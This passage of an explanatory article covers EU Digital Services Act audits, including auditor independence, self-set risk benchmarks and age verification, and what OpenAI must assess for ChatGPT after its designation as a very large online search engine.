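The main criticism of these audits is that the company chooses and pays the auditor. A firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid negative conclusions. To limit this pressure, the DSA bans fees that depend on the result and bars a firm from auditing the same company for more than ten consecutive years. Under the European Commission's regulation, companies should also avoid firms that have advised them on the matters under audit, for example by designing compliance controls or testing content moderation. The regulation prohibits companies from influencing the auditor's methods or conclusions.

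FTI's two negative ratings show that a paid auditor can reject its client's arguments. But whether a site verifies ages is fairly easy to observe. Deciding whether a feed's measures against rabbit holes are "effective" takes much more judgement, so commercial pressure could have more influence there. Readers can look for signs of this influence in the agreements with the auditor that the company has to attach to the audit report. They can also compare how different firms judged the same obligation.

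A second criticism is that the DSA sets no numerical limits for most risks, so auditors have to base their criteria on the company's own benchmarks. Suppose one platform allows five similar videos about dieting in a row and another allows 50. Both could receive a positive conclusion for keeping to their own limits, although the second exposes teenagers to far more repetition. Under the regulation, however, auditors design their own methods and can criticise a weak benchmark, drawing on Commission guidelines, past decisions and other authoritative sources. This works better for protecting minors than for repeated exposure, because the 2025 guidelines provide a common reference on protecting minors. A final decision on TikTok might provide one on repeated exposure.

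Companies also argue that a standard that looks stricter can do harm, as Pornhub does about age verification. This objection is reasonable if the company backs it with evidence. Pornhub could publish data on where its visitors went after it introduced age checks in particular places, and on how safe those other sites are. Without such data, an auditor has little reason to accept the argument as a justification for not verifying ages.

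### What OpenAI has to assess for ChatGPT

The same cycle will soon apply to ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. According to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional obligations. It will have to assess and reduce risks involving illegal content, minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security.

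It is unsettled how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision doesn't appear to separate the functions. The Commission has designated only part of an app before, when it covered Snapchat's social network but not its private messaging.

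Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including ordinary chat anyway. Article 34 requires companies to assess their service and its "related systems", and the chat function may count as one. Suppose a teenager asks ChatGPT for diet advice and it searches the web, then answers a follow-up about fasting without searching. If chat counts as a related system, OpenAI would have to assess both answers. Otherwise it might have to assess only the first, even though the teenager sees a single conversation.

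Even the narrow reading would cover a lot. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI should examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, since this affects which publishers people see, and the DSA lists media pluralism among the interests at risk. They also think the training data is relevant, because it influences the quality and reliability of the answers. OpenAI will also have to consider its advertising system and publish an archive of its ads.

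Outside auditors can prepare by recording whether ChatGPT searched before each answer and reporting results with and without search separately. Suppose ChatGPT recommended fasting to a teenager in 6% of answers with search and 12% of answers without it. An assessment limited to search would leave out the higher rate. The separate figures would remain useful whatever the Commission decides.

The public may not see OpenAI's own risk assessment until about April 2028. Under the European Commission's regulation, the first audit covers a period that begins four months after designation, and the auditor has up to a year from then, until about January 2028, to finish the report. OpenAI then has three months to publish the audit report and the risk assessment.
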